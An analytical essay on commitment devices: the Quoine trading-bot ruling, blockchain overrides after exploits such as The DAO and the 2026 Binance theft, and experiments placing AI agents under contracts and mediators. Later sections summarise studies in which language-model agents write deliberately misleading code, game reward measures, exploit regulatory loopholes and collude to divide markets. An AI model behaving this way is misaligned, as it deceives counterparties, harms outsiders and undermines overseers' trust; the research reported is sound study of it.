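Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded there through an automated program. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that generated most of the exchange's orders, so those orders disappeared. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ETH for them at the best price available.

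B2C2's program offered ETH at about 10 bitcoins each whenever it lacked enough market data. The market rate was about 0.04. Hardly any other offers were left, so the exchange accepted, and B2C2 sold roughly 309 ETH for 3,092 bitcoins. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers made a mistake. No customer would knowingly have paid 250 times the market price. But under the common law rule the court applied, one side's mistake makes a contract void only if the other side knew about it. No person on either side knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

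The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output, so it did only what its programmer had told it to. The court therefore considered what the programmer had known and intended from the time of writing the program until the trades took place. It asked whether the programmer had known that nobody would accept such an offer except by mistake, and had set the price to profit from such a mistake. The evidence showed that the fallback price was a precaution against technical failures, so the trades were valid and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them.

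One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong and would not have expected to keep the money.

The majority's test is easier for designers to predict, since it depends on facts that exist before the trade. It also rewards a programmer for not thinking about how a fallback might affect others. Mance's test would correct more accidents but would leave every very profitable automated trade open to dispute. Under either test, the court looks beyond the code. The majority enforced the outcome the programs produced, but only after examining the programmer's reasons. If a bot were designed to wait for other people's typing errors, it could produce an identical trade and its owner could lose the case.

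The ruling is less helpful for an agent whose developer doesn't know how it will respond to a given input, as is usual with language models. The trial judge expressly left open what should happen when a machine could be said to have a mind of its own. Courts might look to the developer, to whoever deployed the agent, or to what a reasonable person supervising it would have noticed.

### What written terms can add

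Subramanian and Clarke both gave weight to the absence of written terms. One written term might have changed the outcome of the Mango case: "Borrowers promise to repay in full, even if their collateral becomes worthless." US law can treat a promise made with no intention of keeping it as a misrepresentation, so a borrower who accepted this term while planning never to repay might have made one. A borrower who meant to repay but later couldn't would only have broken a contract.

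A relay could similarly require validators to agree either to propose the block whose header they sign or to compensate the people whose trades they expose. Validators who signed would then be making the promise that prosecutors tried to show a signature already implied.

Publishing such terms on a website isn't enough, because anyone can call a smart contract directly without visiting the site. Quoine made a related mistake by relying on a posted document that reserved the right to cancel trades at abnormal prices. The courts held that this document had never become part of its contract with B2C2. A smart contract could avoid the problem by accepting deposits only from accounts that had signed a hash of the terms. The signature would at least prove that whoever controlled the account had agreed to that exact text.

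Written terms don't help much against a thief whom nobody can identify, or who lives where no court will act. If the project checks users' identities to solve this, it gives up the openness that attracts many of them. Written terms also make an institution's behavior harder to predict. An agent can work out from the code what a contract will do with the agent's deposit, and a program such as DUPOC can search for a proof of it, but neither can prove how a judge will interpret a phrase like "abnormal price".

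Users can also have duties beyond those in the terms. Clarke pointed out that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did, which implies that such rules could have made a difference. Laws against market manipulation and computer damage apply whether or not users have agreed to any terms.

Written terms bind the operator too. Under Quoine's agreement with its users, a filled order was irreversible, which helped B2C2 win. An operator who wants the power to undo a trade has to reserve it in terms users have accepted, before it knows which of them will lose.

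## Who can override the code after an exploit, and at what price?

The people who run a blockchain can sometimes undo an exploit without waiting for a court. The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund whose terms said that its code overrode any description of it. Its investors got their money back in 2016 because most of the people running Ethereum agreed to change its records.

### The DAO and the fork

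The DAO had no managers. Investors bought its tokens with ETH and voted on which projects to finance. According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, 11,000 investors put in 12.7 million ETH, which was 14% of all ETH in existence and worth about $150 million at the time.

Investors who disagreed with the majority could withdraw their share into a new fund. The contract paid first and updated the investor's balance afterwards. On Ethereum, a payment can trigger code in the contract that receives it, and this let an attacker withdraw the same share many times. In simplified form, with a share of 10 ETH:

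1. The attacker's contract asks to withdraw 10.
2. The DAO's record shows a balance of 10, so it pays 10.
3. The payment triggers the attacker's code, which asks for 10 again.
4. The DAO hasn't updated its record yet, so it pays another 10.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the attacker stops. Only then does The DAO set the balance to zero.

On 17 June 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ETH, worth about $60 million, from The DAO. The code could have prevented this by setting the attacker's balance to zero before paying. The DAO's rules locked the money in the attacker's new fund for several weeks, which left time for a debate.

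Some people wanted to leave the result alone, since the code had run as written and investors had accepted its authority. Others tried to use the same flaw to get the money back. Fortune (2016) reports that a group of friendly hackers known as Robin Hood partly succeeded.

In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) put a third proposal to the community, a soft fork in which miners would refuse any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its offshoots. This would have frozen the money without returning it. Developers dropped the idea when researchers noticed that it would let anyone flood miners with transactions that took work to check but paid no fee.

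That left a hard fork, a change that older software rejects. It would move the money to a refund contract, but the network would split if some people kept the old software. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that no single entity could make it. The community held an online poll in which each ETH counted as one vote. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports 87% in favour, though the owners of most ETH did not vote.

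The fork took effect on 20 July 2016. Buterin reports in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that it moved about 12 million ETH from the attacker's and the friendly hackers' contracts to the refund contract, and that roughly 85% of miners followed. The fork changed only those balances and left every past block in place, so other people's payments from the preceding weeks still stood, although Fortune called it a full rollback.

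A minority rejected the fork and kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ETH before the fork owned the same amount on both chains, and the attacker kept the 3.6 million ETH on the old chain. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, said the Ethereum Foundation would concentrate on the new chain but had never opposed other uses of the code. The override therefore bound only the people who accepted it, and Ethereum lost part of its community over it.

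### The Parity wallets

Ethereum's users refused a similar request in 2018. The software company Parity had written wallets that required several people's approval for a payment. To save space, the wallets shared one contract that held most of their code. In November 2017 a user discovered that this contract had no owner, became its owner and deleted it, apparently by accident. The 587 wallets that relied on it could no longer send money, which left about 514,000 ETH stuck.

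A proposal called EIP-999 would have restored a repaired copy of the missing contract. In another poll weighted by ETH, about 55% of the votes were against it and 39% were for it. Developers never adopted it, and the money is still stuck.

In one respect, Parity's users had a better case for a rescue than The DAO's investors, because it would have taken nothing from anyone. The DAO's attacker had at least a contested claim to the money. But doing nothing about The DAO would have let the attacker profit, while nobody stood to profit from the Parity accident. Many more voters also had a stake in The DAO. The Parity wallets held only about 0.5% of all ETH, and much of it belonged to a project with close ties to Parity. Many opponents also feared a second rescue would make rescues routine.

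Nobody could have predicted both decisions from the code. An agent that deposits money in a contract on such a network has to guess whether voters will sympathise with it if something goes wrong.

### Who acts, and how fast?

Later overrides have mostly been faster and narrower than the 2016 fork. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies overrides by who can trigger them and how much of the system they affect. In 52 cases with verified details, holders of an emergency key contained the damage in a median of about 30 minutes. Councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks.

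| Override | Who decides | Speed in the cases below | Who else it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause or freeze key** | developers, or a token's issuer | within two hours | users of the contract, or holders of suspect wallets |
| **Security council** | a small group with delegated powers | hours to days | anyone, if the council can change core contracts |
| **Refusing an address** | validators | hours | owners of wrongly listed addresses |
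| **Halt or rollback** | validators | about two hours | everyone on the network |
| **Court order** | a judge | weeks | anyone the order binds |

A pause key in a contract's published code is a borderline case. Like the vending machine's refill function, it is one of the rules users can read, but the code doesn't determine when the key's holder will use it.

**Pause and freeze keys.** Some of Balancer's pools had a pause key that expired after a fixed time, so that eventually nobody could interfere with them. When the November 2025 attack began, the team could still pause the newest version of these pools. Elem and Talmon report that the key for the previous version had expired, and that the attacker drained those pools.

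StakeWise, another project, recovered $20.7 million of the stolen money. Its seven-member emergency group destroyed tokens in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements to an account the project controlled. The team then started a vote on giving up that power. The Sonic network froze the attacker's address within two hours, but the freeze blocked only direct transfers. The attacker signed permissions that let another address collect the tokens, and got away with 78.5% of the money.

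Companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze them in any wallet. In October 2026, thieves took $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* traces the theft to a probable break-in at the system that signs Binance's transfers. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the issuers Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the main transfers.

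In one trade, the thieves swapped $325 million of Tether's tokens for about $285 million in ETH, according to crypto research regulation lab (2026), in *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack*. They gave up more than 12% of the value because ETH has no issuer that can freeze it. Daodu (2026) objects in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers. A thief could even send stolen tokens to a stranger to get the stranger's wallet frozen.

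Arbitrum has a twelve-member security council that can change its core contracts if nine members agree. In April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ETH from a theft at Kelp DAO, a crypto project. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) gives the total theft as $292 million.

According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a transaction in someone else's name. It used that version to transfer the thief's ETH to a holding address, then restored the original contract. These steps ran as one unit, so nobody else could use the temporary function.

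Most replies on Arbitrum's forum thanked the council, but several commenters asked what would stop it from using the same power in a less clear case. One of them, Robby Greenfield, said the action was right but pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address. Others objected that Arbitrum had published no criteria for such actions.

The council acted again about four hours after the Binance theft began, freezing 8,426 ETH and about 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token. Only a vote of ARB holders can release the money. Binance estimated that the whole process would take about 49 days, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Binance also promised the council's members unlimited compensation for any legal liability. In December, CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported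 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the required 150 million.

In May 2025, an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators stopped processing transactions from two of the attacker's addresses, which trapped $162 million. Nobody could return that money without the attacker's signature, so Cetus asked for a change to Sui's rules.

The Sui Foundation organised a vote, and validators representing 90.9% of the deposited tokens voted yes. Elem and Talmon add that the foundation abstained to stay neutral. The money went to an account that needed four of six signatures, from Cetus, the foundation and a security company. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares the decision to the fork over The DAO. On Sui, the validators had frozen the money before the vote, so the voters didn't have to act before the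 thief could move it. But validators with this power can also agree to ignore anyone else's transactions.

On 30 August 2026, an attacker drove up the price of a rarely traded token on the Cronos blockchain and used the token as collateral to borrow about $75 million from Tectonic, a lending platform. The validators halted the chain and restarted it from a point before the attack. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, reports that the validators discarded 11,000 blocks.

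About $6 million had already moved to Ethereum, where Cronos's validators could not recover it. The rollback also erased everyone else's transactions from those two hours, and the chain stayed offline for almost a day. White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, reports that critics called this too drastic a response to a flaw in somebody else's application. Critics also saw it as evidence of central control, because the exchange Crypto.com runs many of the validators.

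A narrower response is sometimes possible. After a theft of about $3.9 million in December 2025, the Flow network halted but kept its history. It restricted 1,060 addresses, fewer than one in 10,000, and destroyed the counterfeit tokens the attacker had created.

*Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that Binance obtained a freezing order from the courts of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone and gave notice of it by sending messages to about 26,000 blockchain addresses. The report appeared 24 days after the theft. A judge can't move ETH without the key, so the order mainly affects exchanges and other companies that would break the law by helping to move the money. A court can also delay another override. Binance agreed to suspend its request to Arbitrum if a court forbids the transfer.

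Overrides caught widely varying shares of the stolen money, such as about 24% for Kelp DAO and about 92% on Cronos. These figures are weak evidence of which type of override works best, because each group could reach only money still on its own network.

Elem and Talmon's success rates should be read with similar caution. They report 38% for key-holders, 54% for councils and 88% for votes, but there were only five votes. In at least two of those, Sui's and one on Gnosis Chain, a faster freeze had already secured the money. The DAO's waiting period also secured the money in 2016. A vote can decide what happens to stolen money, but another mechanism has to keep the money from being moved until the vote is over.

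### What does an override do to a deposit?

Suppose an agent has posted a deposit of 25 with a contract, and can gain 10 by breaking its commitment. If the contract always takes the deposit, a breach costs the agent 15 overall. Now suppose that voters cancel the forfeit with probability *q*. The agent expects to lose 25(1 − *q*), and the deposit deters a breach only if

25(1 − *q*) ≥ 10, which means *q* ≤ 0.6.

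If voters cancel 80% of forfeits, a breach earns 10 − 5 = 5 on average. The contract's code still sets the penalty at 25, but an agent that knows how the voters behave will treat it as 5.

Other overrides have a different effect.

| What the override does, with probability *q* | Average result of a breach | When does a breach pay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancels the forfeit** | 10 − 25(1 − *q*) | if *q* is above 0.6 |
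| **Takes back the gain, keeps the forfeit** | 10(1 − *q*) − 25 | never |
| **Reverses both, as a rollback does** | −15(1 − *q*) | never |

Taking back the gain from a breach strengthens the deterrent, while forgiving the breach weakens it. A rollback falls between the two, since the breaching agent loses less but never profits.

Recovery can make attacks less attractive, but it doesn't replace a penalty. Most attackers in real exploits have no deposit to lose, so recovery alone leaves them with 10(1 − *q*), which is positive unless recovery is certain. In the Cetus case, the override caught 73% of the money but couldn't reach the other $61 million or so.

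The fork over The DAO took away the attacker's gain on the main chain, but it also spared the fund's investors and developers the cost of faulty code. If developers expect such rescues, they have less reason to check their code. A Parity rescue would only have spared people the cost of faulty code, because there was no thief.

### Keep the commitment or repair the mistake?

People who oppose overrides can point out that commitments are valuable because nobody can reopen them. DUPOC cooperates only when it can prove what its opponent will do, and it can't prove how thousands of token holders will vote. A possible override also affects contracts whose users never wanted one, because an agent that reads a contract's code also has to know what the network's operators can do. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 had freezing functions and another 19 could add one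 with minor changes.

Overrides can also hurt third parties. Someone who unknowingly accepts stolen tokens as payment for a car may lose both the car and the money. Voters also decide under pressure from whoever lost the most. The DAO's many investors got a rescue and Parity's users did not, which is hard to explain by a principle both groups could have known in advance.

Supporters of overrides can reply that agents commit to an arrangement as they understand it, and that no designer can foresee every way the code might depart from that understanding. Enforcing a rounding error would carry out an agent's promise only by accident, if at all. Agents may also refuse to post the deposits that commitment depends on if nothing can be repaired after an exploit.

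For example, suppose that joining the contract is worth 2 to an honest agent, but a bug wrongly takes its deposit of 25 in one case out of ten. The average loss is 2.5, so honest agents stay away. If voters cancel half of all forfeits, even though they can't tell an error from a breach, the honest agent's average loss falls to 1.25 and joining is worthwhile. An agent that breaches still loses 12.5 on average to gain 10. Some forgiveness therefore makes the deposit more useful, as long as the share of forfeits cancelled stays well below the limit.

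The two arguments conflict less if the override can only be used to return clearly stolen money and correct clear errors, not to cancel a penalty that an agent knowingly risked. But someone still has to distinguish a theft from a clever trade, and judges and juries have disagreed on that distinction.

### Capturing the override

An attacker can also buy the power to intervene. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that somebody spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain its developers had largely stopped maintaining. The tokens were enough to pass a vote that gave the buyer control of two applications with $9.5 million in assets.

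The attacker got away with $1.8 million before validators paused Neutron and then Cosmos Hub, a connected network. During the pause of about 24 hours, Cosmos Hub's validators moved 1.73 million of its tokens from the attacker's wallet to an account controlled by a group of validator companies. One override limited the damage from the capture of another, and users now had to trust those companies.

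Keys are vulnerable too. In October 2024, attackers who had compromised developers' hardware wallets took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending platform. Its council paused the remaining markets about two hours after the theft began. Elem and Talmon also describe an emergency shutdown that the lending platform MakerDAO built and later abandoned, partly because somebody might trigger it maliciously.

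They propose comparing designs by their expected cost:

standing cost of concentrated power + chance of an exploit × (time to stop it × damage per minute + disruption)

Suppose a contract holds $100 million and has a 10% chance each year of an exploit that drains $100,000 a minute. A single key-holder who responds in 30 minutes limits the loss to $3 million, while a council that takes 75 minutes limits it to $7.5 million. The faster response saves $4.5 million per exploit, or $450,000 a year on average.

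But suppose the key can also move the money, and thieves are 0.5 percentage points more likely to capture it each year than to capture the council. The extra risk adds an expected loss of $500,000 a year, which is more than the saving. If the key can only pause the contract, a thief who captures it can disrupt the contract but can't take the $100 million, and the fast key looks better. These probabilities are invented, and Elem and Talmon admit that designers can't measure the cost of concentrated power with much confidence. Still, the example favours a fast key that can only stop payments, with a slower group deciding where the money goes.

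### Writing the override into the rules

Designers can make interventions more predictable by publishing the conditions for them in advance. Elem and Talmon recommend fixed thresholds for factors such as the type of exploit and the share of the network's money at risk. They would also have a pause key expire only after the code passes agreed security tests, rather than on a fixed date as Balancer's did.

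The Credible Layer lets developers write into code the results that should never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming eligible for liquidation within one transaction. The network's sequencer simulates each transaction and drops any that would produce such a result. Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, adopted this system in January 2026. The check happens before any money moves, but users have to trust the sequencer to apply it, and it catches only the results that developers thought to list.

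Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act requires a stopping mechanism, but only in smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. It applies to companies that sell applications using such contracts and to anyone who deploys them for others in the course of their work. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the requirements as strong access controls, archives of the code and transactions, consistency with the underlying agreement, and a way to stop or interrupt the contract safely. The article does not cover a currency exchange like Balancer unless its contracts also carry out a data-sharing agreement.

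The European Commission has since proposed deleting these requirements in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package was still under negotiation in July 2026, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig. Article 36 remains in force unless a final text removes it.

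## What happens when AI agents are placed under explicit rules?

In theory, mediators and contracts work because agents understand the rules and respond in their own interest. Researchers have tested this by placing learning programs and language models under a stated mechanism and measuring what they do.

### Contracts between learning agents

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents offer each other contracts that transfer reward according to what each agent does. Any agent can veto an offer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract can require a defector to transfer 1.5 units of reward to a cooperator. Each agent then does best by cooperating, whatever the other does, as it did when a defector forfeited a deposit.

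The paper proves that if only one agent makes offers, and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats has the highest possible total payoff. But the proposer keeps the entire gain. For example, A can charge B a signing fee of just under 1. B accepts because it still gets slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, and A gets almost 3. A gets more than it did from the lopsided mediator because the fee transfers the gain without reducing the total. If several agents can make offers, efficiency is no longer guaranteed.

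The researchers then trained agents by trial and error in five games, with two, four or eight agents and five runs of each setup. In one game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but the game rewards agents only for eating apples. Under the contract, an agent also receives a reward for each piece of waste it removes. In almost every setup, agents with contracts earned more in total than agents that learned separately or could only give each other gifts. In the more complex games, ordinary training often settled on poor contracts. Training the agents on random contracts first, then teaching the proposer to choose among them, worked better.

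These experiments confirm that contracts can raise joint reward. They don't show that a proposer learns to keep nearly all the gain, because they measured only total reward and because each contract had a single adjustable number and no separate signing fee. Agents also couldn't break a contract, since it changed their rewards automatically.

### Six language models under four mechanisms

Language models can read a rule they have never trained on, so researchers can test the same model under many mechanisms. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CoopEval* with six models and four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game about paying for a shared benefit. They ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total, and told each model to maximise its own points.

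Under repetition, the same players met again and remembered recent rounds. Under reputation, partners changed, but players saw their current partner's record. For mediation and contracts, every player proposed a design and the group chose one by approval vote. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
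|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning** | 13% | 65% | 20% | 85% | 114% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning** | 9% | 63% | 28% | 87% | 106% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 14% | 59% | 33% | 76% | 83% |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 9% | 54% | 40% | 58% | 78% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 11% | 62% | 38% | 86% | 56% |
| **GPT-4o** | −13% | 50% | 34% | 24% | 45% |
| **Average** | 7% | 59% | 32% | 70% | 80% |
| **Average after adaptation** | 2% | 99% | – | 100% | 100% |

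The last row comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common. The little cooperation there was disappears without a mechanism, but when there is one, mainly the models that use it badly disappear, and almost all the remaining models cooperate.

Most of the models understood the rules well enough to design useful ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about trust, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made joint delegation an equilibrium. One good proposal was usually enough, because the players tended to vote for it. The main exception was GPT-4o, which sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

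The gains from contracts were uneven. Both versions of Gemini averaged more than 100%, which is possible only if others get less than they would from full cooperation. Claude did much worse under contracts than under mediation, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice", though its score was the least consistent. These results come closer to measuring surplus capture than anything in the 2022 experiments, but they don't separate the effect of clever contract terms from the effect of weaker opponents' mistakes.

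Reputation worked poorly, and the average fell further, from 32% to 23%, when players could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. All four mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, so an equilibrium proof is a poor guide to which will work best with actual models.

### A marketplace with an elected mediator

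*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* tests a wider range of rules in a longer game. Eighteen agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, trade three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent can produce only one good. It loses 1 for each unit it produces and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. An agent that produces two units, swaps them for one unit of each other good and consumes those has a net gain of 6 − 2 = 4. A fifth of unsold stock spoils every round, so agents that hoard lose stock.

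Agents can trade only with seven to nine neighbours, whose past behaviour they remember. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The prompt tells each agent that it has no obligation to cooperate and should care only about its own total. Four saboteurs that always cheat join in round 51, four more in round 101 and another eight in round 151, when they make up 16 of the 34 agents.

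The table gives the average gain of an honest agent under each rule.

| Rule added to free communication | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediator that carries out a trade if both sides delegate** | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| **Agents can drop partners and request new ones** | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| **Automatic regulator that warns, fines and suspends** | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
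| **None** | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach** | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation score** | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| **Complaints, at a fee of 1** | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| **Sanctions: pay 1 to cost another agent 3** | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Trade never collapsed, even when the only rule was free communication. That differs from the near-total defection in *CoopEval*, probably because these agents met repeatedly and remembered who had cheated. Gains rose with every wave of saboteurs only under the mediator. They stayed roughly steady under new partners, the regulator and contracts. Under the other rules, gains fell by 8% to 15% between the first and last 50 rounds.

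The regulator divided the gains most equally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the mediator (0 means that everyone has the same). But the regulator's agents gained 17% less on average.

Some of the optional rules seem to have hurt the agents they were meant to help. Agents that could sanction others or file complaints earned 35% to 41% less than agents with no extra rule, even before any saboteur had arrived. The paper attributes the poor results of sanctions to agents leaving the cost of punishment to others, and those of complaints to the filing fee. But agents that ignored these options should have done as well as agents with no extra rule, so the agents must have either used the options badly or traded less because of them.

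Contracts had a similar effect. The agents made 2,717 trades when contracts were available and 12,563 when they could only talk. Agents breached 21% of the 3,330 signed contracts that came due. The penalty was twice the value of one unit of a needed good, so breaching a small contract left an agent worse off. At least some of the agents that breached may have misjudged the rule or run out of goods.

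*CoopEval* found contracts more effective than mediation, but its contracts were much simpler to use than those in the marketplace. The group chose one contract, each player accepted or refused it once, and the payments followed automatically. In the marketplace, two agents had to propose, review, sign and carry out a new contract for each deal. The results conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies used the word "contract" for different institutions.

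### How far can we trust the mediator's win?

The prompts favoured the mediator. Agents designed it and voted on it in the first round, but the instructions included a sample design that carried out a trade if both sides delegated and cancelled it if only one did. In every later round, the prompt called delegation "your strongest tool against defection" and advised agents to use it with known cheats. The experiment therefore tested the mediator together with advice to use it.

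The researchers also ran each rule only once. They later attacked the mediator with saboteurs that used a language model to decide what to say, and tried six versions of the saboteurs' instructions. The first version raised honest agents' gains by 14%. The researchers attribute this to the extra trade these saboteurs added, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce such a result. The mediator's 15% lead over the second-best rule is about the same size, so a second run might put the second-best rule ahead. The mediator's 29% lead over communication alone is more convincing.

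The strongest attack cut honest agents' gains by 13%. Saboteurs cited real trades from the public record and added a motive that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. In the 50 rounds after the first saboteurs arrived, honest agents made 29% fewer trades with each other than in the run where saboteurs only cheated. The attack worked by damaging trust between agents, which the mediator's rule doesn't protect.

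The saboteurs also had instructions to vote for a mediator that didn't cancel one-sided trades, but the vote took place in round 1 and they arrived in round 51. The mediator survived hostile traders, but the experiment didn't test whether it would survive hostile voters, like those who captured Beanstalk and Neutron.

The study also did not try a different model. In *CoopEval*, the payoff under mediation ranged from 24% for GPT-4o to 87% for Gemini, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of mechanism. In the simulated markets of *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing only the rules of exchange shifted outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did.

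### Can language models use each other's source code?

A program like DUPOC needs a proof about its opponent, but a language model can read the opponent's code and predict what the opponent will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, first tested whether models can read such code accurately. A model was given one of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether that program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

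The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a random string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Programs with random elements were harder for the models. An error rate of 16% would matter a great deal for a program like DUPOC, whose guarantee against exploitation depends on never being wrong about an opponent's cooperation.

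In a second experiment, agents using the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received the other's code as input. After every ten-round match, both agents saw the opposing program and could rewrite their own. Each agent had one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten runs of ten matches.

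The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often and were the only ones that regularly wrote misleading code, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. In evolutionary simulations based on these results, the outcome depended on the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, plain payoff maximisers took over.

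These results provide less evidence about program equilibrium than the setup suggests, because the programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match and then relied increasingly on the opponent's past moves. In a repeated game, tit for tat works without access to source code. The second experiment also used only one model, and another model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently developed the idea of using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code.

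*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with plain English. The first player has 60 units and can share them equally or keep them all. Each of nine strategies is a short text, and a language model reads both players' texts and decides what the first player's strategy implies. The best strategy was to share with anyone who would share in return. Sharing only with cooperators who don't subsidise cheats came a close second, and always keeping everything came last.

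This result held when Glass repeated all 81 decisions with two other models, which agreed with the original on 79 and 78. All three models also had two copies of the winning strategy share with each other. The strategy's text doesn't determine this outcome, because "share if the other would share with me" is equally consistent with both sharing and both refusing. DUPOC cooperates with its copy because of Löb's theorem, whereas here the copies share because the judging model chose sharing over refusing. The outcome therefore depends on the judging model's tendencies as well as on the players' strategies.

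The ranking also depends on the payoffs and on which strategies Glass included. Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the recipient gains about five times what the sharer loses. In simulated populations under strong competition, players who always share died out in about 80% of the starting mixtures, because some conditional cooperators punish them for supporting cheats.

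### Have agents gamed the rules?

Most of these experiments gave agents little opportunity to look for loopholes, because the agents chose from a fixed list of actions and the software applied the rules correctly. An agent could misuse a contract or vote for a bad mediator, but it couldn't exploit a rounding error like the one in Balancer.

Agents that write code have more freedom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) studies language models that write strategies as programs and receive feedback on measures such as equality and efficiency. According to the marketplace paper, this research found that agents could exploit how these measures were defined without making anyone better off, either by manipulating the state of the game or by bypassing the way it normally changes.

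*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tests for loopholes by training models in simulated institutions with written regulations. A strategy counts as a loophole if it obeys the current rules but exploits something unclear or unintended in them. The researchers patch the rules after each successful exploit and continue training, so the models have to find new exploits. This resembles the real contest between attackers and developers more closely than a mechanism with fixed rules does.

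Agents can also follow the rules and cooperate at someone else's expense. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which language models with competing profit goals divided markets between them. It also reports that Syrnikov and colleagues needed strict enforcement to curb such collusion. A mechanism that helps sellers in these markets keep promises could make collusion easier. The payoffs in *CoopEval* do not include this harm to outsiders.

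### What have tests shown about agent economies?

Some economists expect AI agents to lower transaction costs so much that people could have a tailored contract for almost any exchange. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) cites one version of this idea, the "Coasean Singularity", named after Ronald Coase, who studied how bargaining can resolve conflicts of interest when transaction costs are low. The proposal depends on agents being able to write good contracts and on something making them comply.

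Wyse and colleagues tested a small part of this with a board game. Two players cross a four-by-four grid and pay a coloured chip for each square, but neither starts with chips of the other's colour. On some boards both need help, while on others only one does. Before playing, they can negotiate a contract in one of three forms:

- **A list of squares.** The software transfers the promised chip when a player reaches a listed square. A player who promised a chip and can't supply it scores zero.
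- **The negotiation itself.** A separate language model rereads the conversation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
- **A share of the final score.** One player promises the other some of its points for finishing.

In one experiment, six AI models played a game on 80 boards. Contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading, which worked poorly on boards where only one player needed help. But each model played only against a copy of itself, and the same judging model interpreted every contract, so the results don't show how agents from different companies would fare.

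*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) removed automatic enforcement. Two agents negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language, then decided each week whether to honour it as prices changed and food spoiled. When conditions were predictable, the models usually agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. In one very unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings did, and a simple negotiating formula outperformed the language models. The language models rarely included terms for what should happen if something went wrong unless the prompt asked for them.

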